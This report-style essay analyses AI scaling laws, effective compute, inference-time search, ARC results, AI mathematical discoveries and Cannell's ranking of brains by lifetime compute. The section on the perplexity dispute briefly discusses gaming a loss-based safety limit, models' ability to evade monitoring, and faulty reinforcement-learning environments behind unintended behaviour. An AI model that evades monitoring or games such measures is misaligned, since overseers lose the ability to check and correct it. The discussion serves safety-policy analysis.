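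*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Two broad capability indices show no such change. Cotra and Denain both work with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing out its reasoning can score well on capability tests without predicting text any better.

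The cause of the faster fall is in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute would have taken effect within a few months. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. If gw is right, the faster fall is a one-time catch-up and shouldn't continue for long.

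Capability trends also differ between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. He suspects that both accelerations began when the companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic did later. The available scores are sparse, and METR favours a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, in which AI's help with research plays a large part.

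### What could produce a power law?

Learners that never search for a rule can also produce a smooth fall in loss, so the curve alone doesn't show that a model is working steadily through better and better hypotheses. For example, a learner could store every example and answer each new question with the answer to the nearest stored one. If the examples vary in d independent ways, the distance to the nearest one shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) as their number n grows, and for smooth rules the error shrinks with it. The error therefore follows a power law, and with ten dimensions, ten times as many examples cut it by about 21%.

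Blind search could also follow a power law. With compute C, Levin's search reaches programs of about log₂ C bits. If each extra bit removed 12% of the remaining loss above the floor, that loss would fall as C^(−0.18), the rate in the table for Chinchilla. Language models can't learn this way, because after 10^26 operations the search would still be limited to programs of about 86 bits, but the shape of the loss curve alone doesn't rule it out.

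Preetum Nakkiran adapted Levin's method to learning in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (2021). His universal learner works through a list of all learning algorithms. Given n examples, it trains a slowly growing number of them on part of the data, tests them on the rest and keeps the best. It eventually tries every algorithm, so in the long run its error falls as fast as that of the best algorithm within a chosen time limit, whatever the source of the data. Selecting among the algorithms increases the running time only slightly.

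The result proves that a search over learners can achieve the best possible exponent, but it doesn't predict its value. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, which takes a very large amount of data to reach. If the learner tries log₂ n algorithms on n examples, ten trillion examples let it try only the first 43, and programs that early in the list are only about five bits long. Nakkiran presents the construction as theoretical and philosophical, with no practical use.

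In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues offered an explanation that yields scaling exponents. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and that a network learns the most frequently needed ones first. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then once the network has learned n skills, the remaining ones contribute a loss proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

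If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the number of skills it learns from D tokens grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), which is always slower than its fall as parameters increase.

Michaud's team tested the idea on a large collection of lamp puzzles, with extra inputs that identified each puzzle. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The network learned each one abruptly, as in the experiments on hidden progress, but the average loss across the puzzles fell as a smooth power law. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the average of thousands of separate searches, each of which shows no improvement until it succeeds.

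The predicted relationship between the exponents fits real language models less well. In Hoffmann's original fit, α is 0.34, so the data exponent should be 0.25, and Hoffmann's team found 0.28. In Besiroglu's corrected fit, α is 0.348, which predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. This mismatch is evidence against the simplest version of the model, though a version in which rarer skills take more parameters might still fit the data.

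In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Marc Finzi and colleagues consider a learner with a fixed amount of computing time. They use the minimum description length principle to choose among programs that can predict the data within that time. The length of the chosen program, which they call epiplexity, measures how much structure the learner can use. The bits still needed to encode the data are random to this learner. For example, encrypted text is noise to a learner without enough time to find the key.

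One can estimate the amount of structure from the training curve, by adding up how far the loss at each token exceeds the final loss. The fitted formula allows a rough calculation for Chinchilla. If we treat its data term as the learning curve of a single run, the excess over 1.4 trillion tokens is

D · (B/D^β) · β/(1 − β) ≈ 6.1 × 10^10 nats,

or about 88 billion bits, a little more than one bit per parameter. With ten times the compute and √10 times the text, the figure rises to about 182 billion bits.

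By this calculation, ten times the compute roughly doubles what gradient descent learns, adding about 94 billion bits, a figure that Levin's bound could not provide. The same increase lets a blind search find programs 3.3 bits longer. By Achille and Soatto's theorem, each bit relevant to a problem halves the search needed to solve it. Most of what a language model learns is irrelevant to any given problem, so the total doesn't directly show how many more problems the model can solve. But it does explain how improvements that look small in nats per token can still matter a great deal.

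All of these accounts are consistent with a power law, so researchers need other measurements to choose between them. Nakkiran's theorem implies that a fixed learner could eventually match the exponent of any rival that runs in the same time. Michaud's model requires sudden gains on individual skills and a particular relationship between exponents. Finzi's theory makes no distinctive prediction about the shape of the curve, but it implies that a model can learn very different amounts from two datasets with the same final loss, and that the difference should appear on a new kind of task.

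### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen proposed a more ambitious interpretation in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3. Released in May 2020, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but otherwise much the same design. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built in that ability. Branwen took this as evidence that simple networks with simple training methods become intelligent if they are large enough and learn from sufficiently varied data.

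He explains this as a competition among hypotheses. A large network contains a vast number of sub-models. Those that memorise facts or use superficial patterns do well early in training because they are easy to represent. As the data accumulate, a sub-model that memorises has to keep growing, while one that has captured the underlying rule stays the same size. Eventually the rule becomes the simplest way to predict the data, and the network switches to it.

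Addition shows why memorising must fail at some point. There are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and a table of their sums would need 17 trillion bits. All of GPT-3's weights, at 16 bits each, hold fewer than 3 trillion. Its results suggest that it was partway through the transition from memorising sums to learning how to add. According to OpenAI's paper on the model, after seeing examples GPT-3 got virtually all two-digit additions right, about 80% of three-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But someone who has mastered written addition wouldn't lose nearly this much accuracy when the numbers gain two digits.

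Branwen expects later skills to be more general, including methods for learning new tasks, whereas in Michaud's model they are simply rarer. The loss curve doesn't show which view is right, and Branwen acknowledged that nobody knew what abilities each further reduction in loss would bring. He called GPT-3's design obsolete and expected better methods, not just greater size, to make such models much more powerful.

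### The same performance with less compute

Improvements in method are the main evidence against explaining progress by search volume alone. DeepMind's Chinchilla is an early example. Its predecessor, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two training runs used roughly equal compute, yet Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher. According to Besiroglu's fit, a model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the operations. The training method was otherwise similar, so the reduction came mainly from better balancing model size and the amount of text.

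Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, a network could be trained to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times fewer operations, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Genewein and colleagues cite more recent, higher estimates of about 3 times a year for images, with similar results for language, and about 6 times a year for modern models on a range of tests. Most of the gains came from many small changes.

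Effective compute combines these savings with the actual number of operations. If algorithms improve by a factor of three each year for three years, a developer who then uses 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 27 × 10^25, the number of operations the original methods would have needed for the same result. Genewein's team estimate the annual growth in effective compute by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They warn that all three factors are uncertain and that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

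The first section proposed testing the compute claim by asking whether two systems with the same training compute could differ as much as systems whose compute differs a thousandfold. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to tripling compute every year, it creates a gap that large in a little over six years. If it is equivalent to multiplying compute by six every year, it does so in less than four. The claim therefore fails for models from different periods if these rates hold. It does better for models from the same period, because their developers know most of the same methods.

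The claim that compute determines ability becomes nearly true by definition if "compute" means effective compute, because researchers calculate effective compute from performance. If a new method doubled ability per operation, effective compute would rise by however much was needed to account for the improvement. The concept is useful for describing trends, and the forecasts discussed later rely on it, but it isn't independent evidence that the amount of search matters more than its efficiency.

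The efficiency gain from better algorithms also depends on scale, so a single yearly factor is a simplification. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose loss falls faster as compute grows. The advantage of transformers is therefore modest in small training runs but grows to be enormous in large ones, so this part of the efficiency gain can't be separated from the amount of compute used.

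The best scores in *Prescriptive Scaling* are harder to reconcile with rapid progress in algorithms. If each year's methods achieved more with the same compute, the best reachable score should have risen on most tests, but it stayed the same. This may be partly because the study covers public models, while estimates such as Epoch's include the leading commercial ones. The result at least suggests that much of the recent progress is concentrated in certain abilities, especially mathematical reasoning.

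The cost of running trained models has also fallen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on standard tests. Genewein's team cite their finding that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3 for models whose weights are public. Developers have also achieved some of their best results by using more compute on each answer, so the record score can rise while the price of reaching a given score falls.

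*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. These models included some of the most capable of their time. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this but added that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Developers test new methods by training models, so a company with more compute can find better algorithms sooner. The compute claim could therefore be partly right about how the field advances even where it is wrong about individual models.

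### The dispute over perplexity

Prediction loss is an obvious alternative if neither compute nor any single test measures ability well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. He published the losses of OpenAI's models as a first step towards shared safety standards, under which developers would agree on limits and not pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

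overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss per token, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that the first stage of training continues to improve.

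The improvement in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's test data is hard to translate into compute because the loss floor is unknown. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178), as in Besiroglu's fit, the improvement corresponds to about 13 times the effective compute with a floor of 0.5, or about 125 times with a floor of 0.65. The abilities that appear at each level of loss are even harder to predict. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had foreseen which abilities would arrive at which losses.

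On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the proposal to superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits they proposed could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

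A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute because it accounts for better algorithms. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the operations could stay below a compute limit indefinitely. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus made this point in support of the proposal, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool, welcomed OpenAI's openness, and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan made three objections to basing a limit on loss.

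First, loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, in Pachocki's data, a model's written reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity, even when it greatly improves the answers.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by adjusting how it trains. Even an innocent choice, such as the length of tokens, changes the loss. Suppose a model needs a million bits to encode a file. If the developer divides the file into 400,000 tokens, the loss is 2.5 bits per token. If longer tokens reduce the count to 350,000, the same model's loss is 2.86. Measuring bits per character would solve this problem but wouldn't prevent deliberate changes to the training. An outside examiner with access to the model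 and a secret test set could catch some of those changes.

The third objection is that a limit on only the first stage of training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited, as Lorica points out, and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

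Kaplan would therefore track three other measures alongside loss: overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He calls the evidence for his concerns preliminary and circumstantial. Loss is useful alongside these measures because it can keep falling measurably after models have solved every existing test, whereas an index of abilities constantly needs harder tests.

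## Search while answering: repeated attempts, program search and discovery

A model can also search after training, while it works on a question. It can try many separate answers, or write a long chain of reasoning in which it tests ideas and drops the ones that fail. Developers pay for training once, but this search adds to the cost of every question.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and a checker recognises a correct answer. All n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

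1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.001, the model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of success and 4,603 for a 99% chance. If better training raises p to 0.01, 69 attempts are enough for an even chance.

Results on a whole set of problems improve much more slowly, because p varies between problems. The table compares two sets. In the first, p is 0.001 for every problem. The second is split into five equal groups, with p equal to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001.

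| Attempts per problem | Solved if p is always 0.001 | Solved if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 54.7% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 74.5% |

The first 1,000 attempts solve 55% of the problems in the mixed set, and the next 9,000 add only 20 percentage points because the remaining problems have a very small p.

Bradley Brown and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They gave a model bug reports from software projects and used each project's tests as the checker. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Over up to 10,000 attempts, the share of problems solved often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2025 that a power law appears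 across a set of problems when enough of them have a p close to zero, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts.

Without a reliable checker, making more attempts eventually stops helping. One substitute is to choose the most common answer, but if the correct answer appears in 0.1% of attempts and a particular wrong one in 5%, more attempts only make the wrong choice more certain. An imperfect checker also limits the gains. At the same 0.1% success rate, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones would accept about one correct answer and ten wrong ones in 1,000 attempts. Only about 9% of the accepted answers would be correct, and that proportion would be the same with a million attempts.

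Brown's team measured the gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it on competition mathematics. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that a small Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the researchers had to pick one answer by voting or with a second model, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. These results are good evidence that more search helps, but only where a checker can identify which attempt succeeded.

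### Trading training for inference

Each step in a chain of reasoning can use the results of earlier steps, while separate attempts can't use each other's results. Achille and Soatto give the example of a model looking for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. The model recalls a theorem that limits the possible rational solutions to the 32 positive and negative factors of 120. It tries 1, −1 and 2, finds that 2 works, divides the expression by x − 2 and factors what remains to get the other zeros, 5 and −12. Without the theorem, which it learned in training, the model would have had infinitely many fractions to consider.

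In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much training compute can replace search during play. He trained networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The program searches through possible continuations before each move, so extra compute can go into either training or search. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed to play equally well to about a fifteenth, until the program was hardly searching at all.

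Whether such a trade saves compute overall depends on how often people use the model. Suppose the same rate applied to a language model, and a developer could either raise training compute from 10^24 to 10^25 operations or raise the compute used for each answer from 10^15 to 15 × 10^15 operations. The larger training run would use less total compute after about 640 million answers. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, but a laboratory working on a few famous problems never would, so it should use more compute on each answer.

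How much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace also depends on the kind of training. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines the graphs OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on a mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord extrapolates that the same improvement through more reinforcement learning would take about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Increasing inference compute looks more effective by this comparison, but reinforcement learning was then a small part of the cost of training, so large increases in it were still affordable.

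### The ARC puzzles

Researchers can use the ARC puzzles to compare very different kinds of search on the same task. François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence as efficient skill learning appears earlier in this report, published them in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The solver can check a possible rule against the example pairs, but a wrong rule can also fit them.

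Explicit program search came first. The winner of a 2020 contest, who competed as icecuber, wrote about 140 grid transformations by hand and had a program combine up to four of them in sequence. There are nearly 400 million sequences of four. The method solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replaced the fixed list with a language model. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 programs per puzzle, far fewer than 400 million, but each was much more likely to be useful. The programs that fitted the examples gave the right answer on about half of a public set.

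The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, then tested reasoning models. The table gives the models' scores on the original puzzles and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that the foundation released in March 2025 to resist brute-force search.

| System and date | Original puzzles | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts, December 2024 | 75.7% | about $26 | – | – |
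| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts, December 2024 | 87.5% | about $4,500 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The two o3 rows show the effect of volume alone, because the model is the same in both. Using about 172 times the compute halved its error rate, an average gain of 1.6 percentage points per doubling. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher at less than a 380th of the cost. Cheaper hardware or lower prices may explain some of that saving, and the newer model may have used more training compute, but the search for each answer had clearly become much more efficient. By early 2026, Deep Think was close to the maximum score on the original puzzles and well above the human average of about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation has since moved to interactive games, where players must discover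 the rules by acting.

Small systems can also solve some puzzles without learning from outside data. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), Isaac Liao and Albert Gu start with a random network of 76,000 weights and train it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. Following the minimum description length principle, training looks for a short description of the puzzle's grids, and the network fills in the missing grid as part of that description. The method solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. This is the most direct test of the idea that compression produces generalization, and the results partly support it. But Liao and Gu designed the network to treat all colours alike and all directions alike, which suits these puzzles and accounts for part of its ability. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights,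 reached 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, though it trained on many ARC puzzles rather than one at a time.

### Mathematical discoveries

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of search, because their solutions can't be in the training data. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers fully solve about 63% of these problems and solve special cases of another 27%. One of the papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions.

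Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which Leech and colleagues estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Claude model that found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm wrote 14 million tokens, within the same range. Blind search would need far more. A vocabulary of 5,000 words gives 25 million two-word phrases, which would take 50 million words to write out. A model could not find a 62-page proof, like the one about equations, unless it already gave useful steps a high probability. The evidence therefore favours efficiency within each problem.

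Trying thousands of problems also mattered, since it is itself a search for the ones the model can solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are 9% of those it tried, and the fully solved ones are about 6%. If the failures cost as much as the successes, a full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000 on average. The most important result in the release excludes part of the region where the Riemann zeta function might have had zeros. It didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more compute.

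Efficiency is harder to judge when a company reports only its successes. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) puts the token cost at under $2,000 per problem, and points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had spent that much on without success. thezvi quotes OpenAI's wording in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and it could also mean $2,000 for all ten.

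Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which undermines some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a general statement about where the zeta function's zeros lie, isn't a counterexample either. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with internal Claude models. A talent mainly for counterexamples would suggest a search through many candidates, because a machine can test them quickly and a single number or graph that breaks a rule disproves it. But these results are weaker evidence against such a search than they seem. Software can check a formal proof as reliably as a counterexample, so a general proof can also come from trial and error. The small number of tokens is better evidence against a search through many candidates.

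More results also don't mean proportionally more progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that submissions of mathematics papers have doubled in some areas in under a year, but that the value of AI's contributions is hard to measure. Software security offers a clearer comparison because researchers rate the flaws they find. Reports of severe flaws have generally grown more slowly than reports of minor ones, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown even more slowly. We would expect this pattern if a larger search mostly found less important results, although defenders may also have fixed some serious flaws before anyone could exploit them.

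### A guided search for curves

Mathematicians have spent decades searching for elliptic curves of high rank, and the history of the record makes it unusually easy to distinguish the effect of better guidance from that of more computing power. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rational points are those where x and y are both fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third, so known points lead to new ones. The rank is the number of independent points of infinite order needed to generate the rest this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

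In 2006, the record rank had stood at 24 for six years. Noam Elkies then found a family of curves with one adjustable number, t, in which curves generally have at least 17 independent points. Within the family he found a curve of rank at least 25 on 21 April, one of at least 26 on 25 April, and two on 1 May, one of at least 27 and one of at least 28, the last with t = −9529/5471 (Elkies, 2026, *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*). Only about 120 million fractions, positive and negative, have a numerator and denominator no larger than 10,000, so a computer could check them all quickly.

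The next step took 18 years. Quanta Magazine reports that Zev Klagsbrun offered Elkies computing power and fast code in 2019 and persuaded him to resume the search. In 2024, they found a curve of rank at least 29 in the same family. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024), they used a sieve to pick out promising values of t, then looked for points beyond the original 17 and found 12 on this curve. Searching further in the same family raised the record by one, compared with the four gained in ten days by the earlier, better choice of where to look.

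In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, Epoch AI set rank 30 as a challenge for AI, hoping that a solution would come from a useful new idea. An internal version of Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, found a curve of rank at least 30 in August 2026 and, three days later, one of rank at least 31. Bischoff points out in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that the prompt was relatively simple, but that Alpöge and Howell know the field well. Elkies checked that neither curve belongs to his family of curves. As of 25 August, Alpöge and Howell hadn't revealed their method, so it was unclear how much the result owed to a new idea and how much to computing power.

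Elkies also describes a smaller success that needed little brute force. In 2007 he gave enough information for others to reconstruct the full equation for his family, but he never published the equation itself, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. Michael Rubinstein was the first to reconstruct it, in August 2026, with help from Claude and Grok.

People soon extended the record again. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) credits a curve of rank at least 32 to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. The curve's coefficients, listed with the 32 independent points in *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), have 71 and 106 digits. Anyone can check the points with a computer, but no blind search would have found the curve, because there are about 10^177 pairs of coefficients of that size. The searches of 2006 and 2024 succeeded because a mathematical idea had first reduced the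 number of candidates.

### Choosing experiments

In much of science, testing an idea is expensive, so choosing good tests matters more than running many. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each run ends after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's "experimental taste".

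TasteVal compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37) and about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, up from every 14 months before, while their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Newer models reach a given result with far fewer experiments, but their final results are not much better. This is strong evidence that search efficiency can improve quickly, though the measure counts only the compute the experiments use, and a model may save experiments by thinking longer about each one.

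A related test shows how efficiency and volume work together. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which AI agents tried to make a small language model train faster by improving the rule that updates its weights. Each agent's score is how much it closed the gap between the starting method and the human record. We can calculate the scores after one day from the listed results.

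| Model | After one day | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8.4% | 3.7 days |

Fable 5 achieved more in one day than GPT-5.6 Sol did in six. Extra time also helped the better searchers most. Fable 5 doubled its score after the first day, while Muse Spark 1.1 gained about one percentage point in almost three more days. Small differences between the agents mean little because they used different software and ran for different lengths of time, but the differences here are large.

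Such tasks have a score but no clear end point, so the agent must also decide when to stop. Achille and Soatto show that a solver that can forecast its gains faces what economists call a Pandora's box problem. Suppose an experiment costs 1 and has a 20% chance of a result worth 10. If the best result so far is worth 3, another experiment has an expected gain of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which is more than it costs. If the best result is worth 6, the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it is better to stop. Without a forecast, the solver can't make this calculation and must use a general tree search instead.

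### Judgement without a checker

No program can check whether a research question is worth asking. Anthropic used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test how well models share experts' judgement. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 48% of the pairs at low reasoning effort, no better than chance, and on 60% at maximum effort. Other researchers would agree with them on an estimated 77%. More inference compute seems to help even here, but the gain is only about 11 pairs.

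In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals were similar to the published work in broad direction but matched it much less well on specific approaches. This is evidence that generating many proposals, which is easy, doesn't substitute for judgement. It isn't conclusive, because a good idea that no human had in 2026 would also score badly.

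Choosing questions seems harder for AI models than working on them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

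## Brains and machines ranked by lifetime compute

If computation largely determines intelligence, the rule should hold for brains as well as machines. In 2022, Jacob Cannell put both on one scale by estimating how many operations each performs while it learns. His formula is

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of training steps. In a brain, the operations happen at synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and Cannell counts them from birth to roughly the age of maturity. He proposed that the relative intelligence of the best systems is simply proportional to P.

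The proposal's two conditions are that a system's design and learning method are flexible and efficient, and that its capacity grows roughly in proportion to its data. Capacity is the number of bits a system can store in its connections, at about five bits per synapse. Data are the bits it receives through its senses or training set.

### The ranking

Cannell picked eight brains or parts of brains and nine neural networks. The table shows ten of these and Ethereum mining, which he also listed.

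| System | Operations while learning | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | 10^5 | 10^8 |
| DQN (plays Atari games) | 4 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| AlexNet (classifies photographs) | 5 × 10^17 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
| VPT (plays Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 |
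| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | 10^14 | 6 × 10^10 to 10^15 |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | 0 | 0 |

The bee's figure of 10^17 operations is the product of a billion synapses, 100 operations per synapse per second, and a million seconds (about 12 days) to reach maturity. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a worker bee has about 810,000 neurons, so a billion synapses would mean roughly 1,200 per neuron. Twelve days may be too short, because workers spend about three weeks on tasks inside the hive before they start foraging, according to *Analysis of Dendritic Specializations in Two Classes of Kenyon Cells*. Using three weeks instead would nearly double the total, which hardly matters on a scale this wide.

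Cannell starts with 200 trillion synapses for the human brain. At 100 operations per second each, they perform 2 × 10^16 operations per second, which he rounds to 10^16. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this gives 10^25 operations.

But neurons send signals only about once a second on average, and 100 per second is closer to their maximum. If we count only the signals the brain sends, the total falls a hundredfold to 10^23. Cannell uses the higher, "dense" count instead of this "sparse" one because a typical artificial network multiplies every weight at every step, even when the input is zero. The dense count therefore estimates the compute a conventional network would need to do what the brain does.

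The choice changes how the animals compare with machines but not their order among themselves, because they all fall by the same factor. By the sparse count, a human learns with a third of the operations used to train GPT-3, and the bee drops below the Atari player. Cannell later also gave a higher figure. Since most possible connections in the cortex don't exist, he estimated that a graphics chip would need 10^17 operations per second to run a model of the brain, or 10^26 over a billion seconds.

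### What the ranking can test

Cannell's full table, which also includes a lizard, ranks its six whole brains in the order most people would expect, but the number of synapses or the time to maturity alone would give the same order. Time to maturity rises from about a day for the roundworm to three years for the raven and three decades for the human. Because both factors rank the six animals identically, the table can't show that their product is the right measure. Testing that would require animals with large brains and short childhoods, or the reverse.

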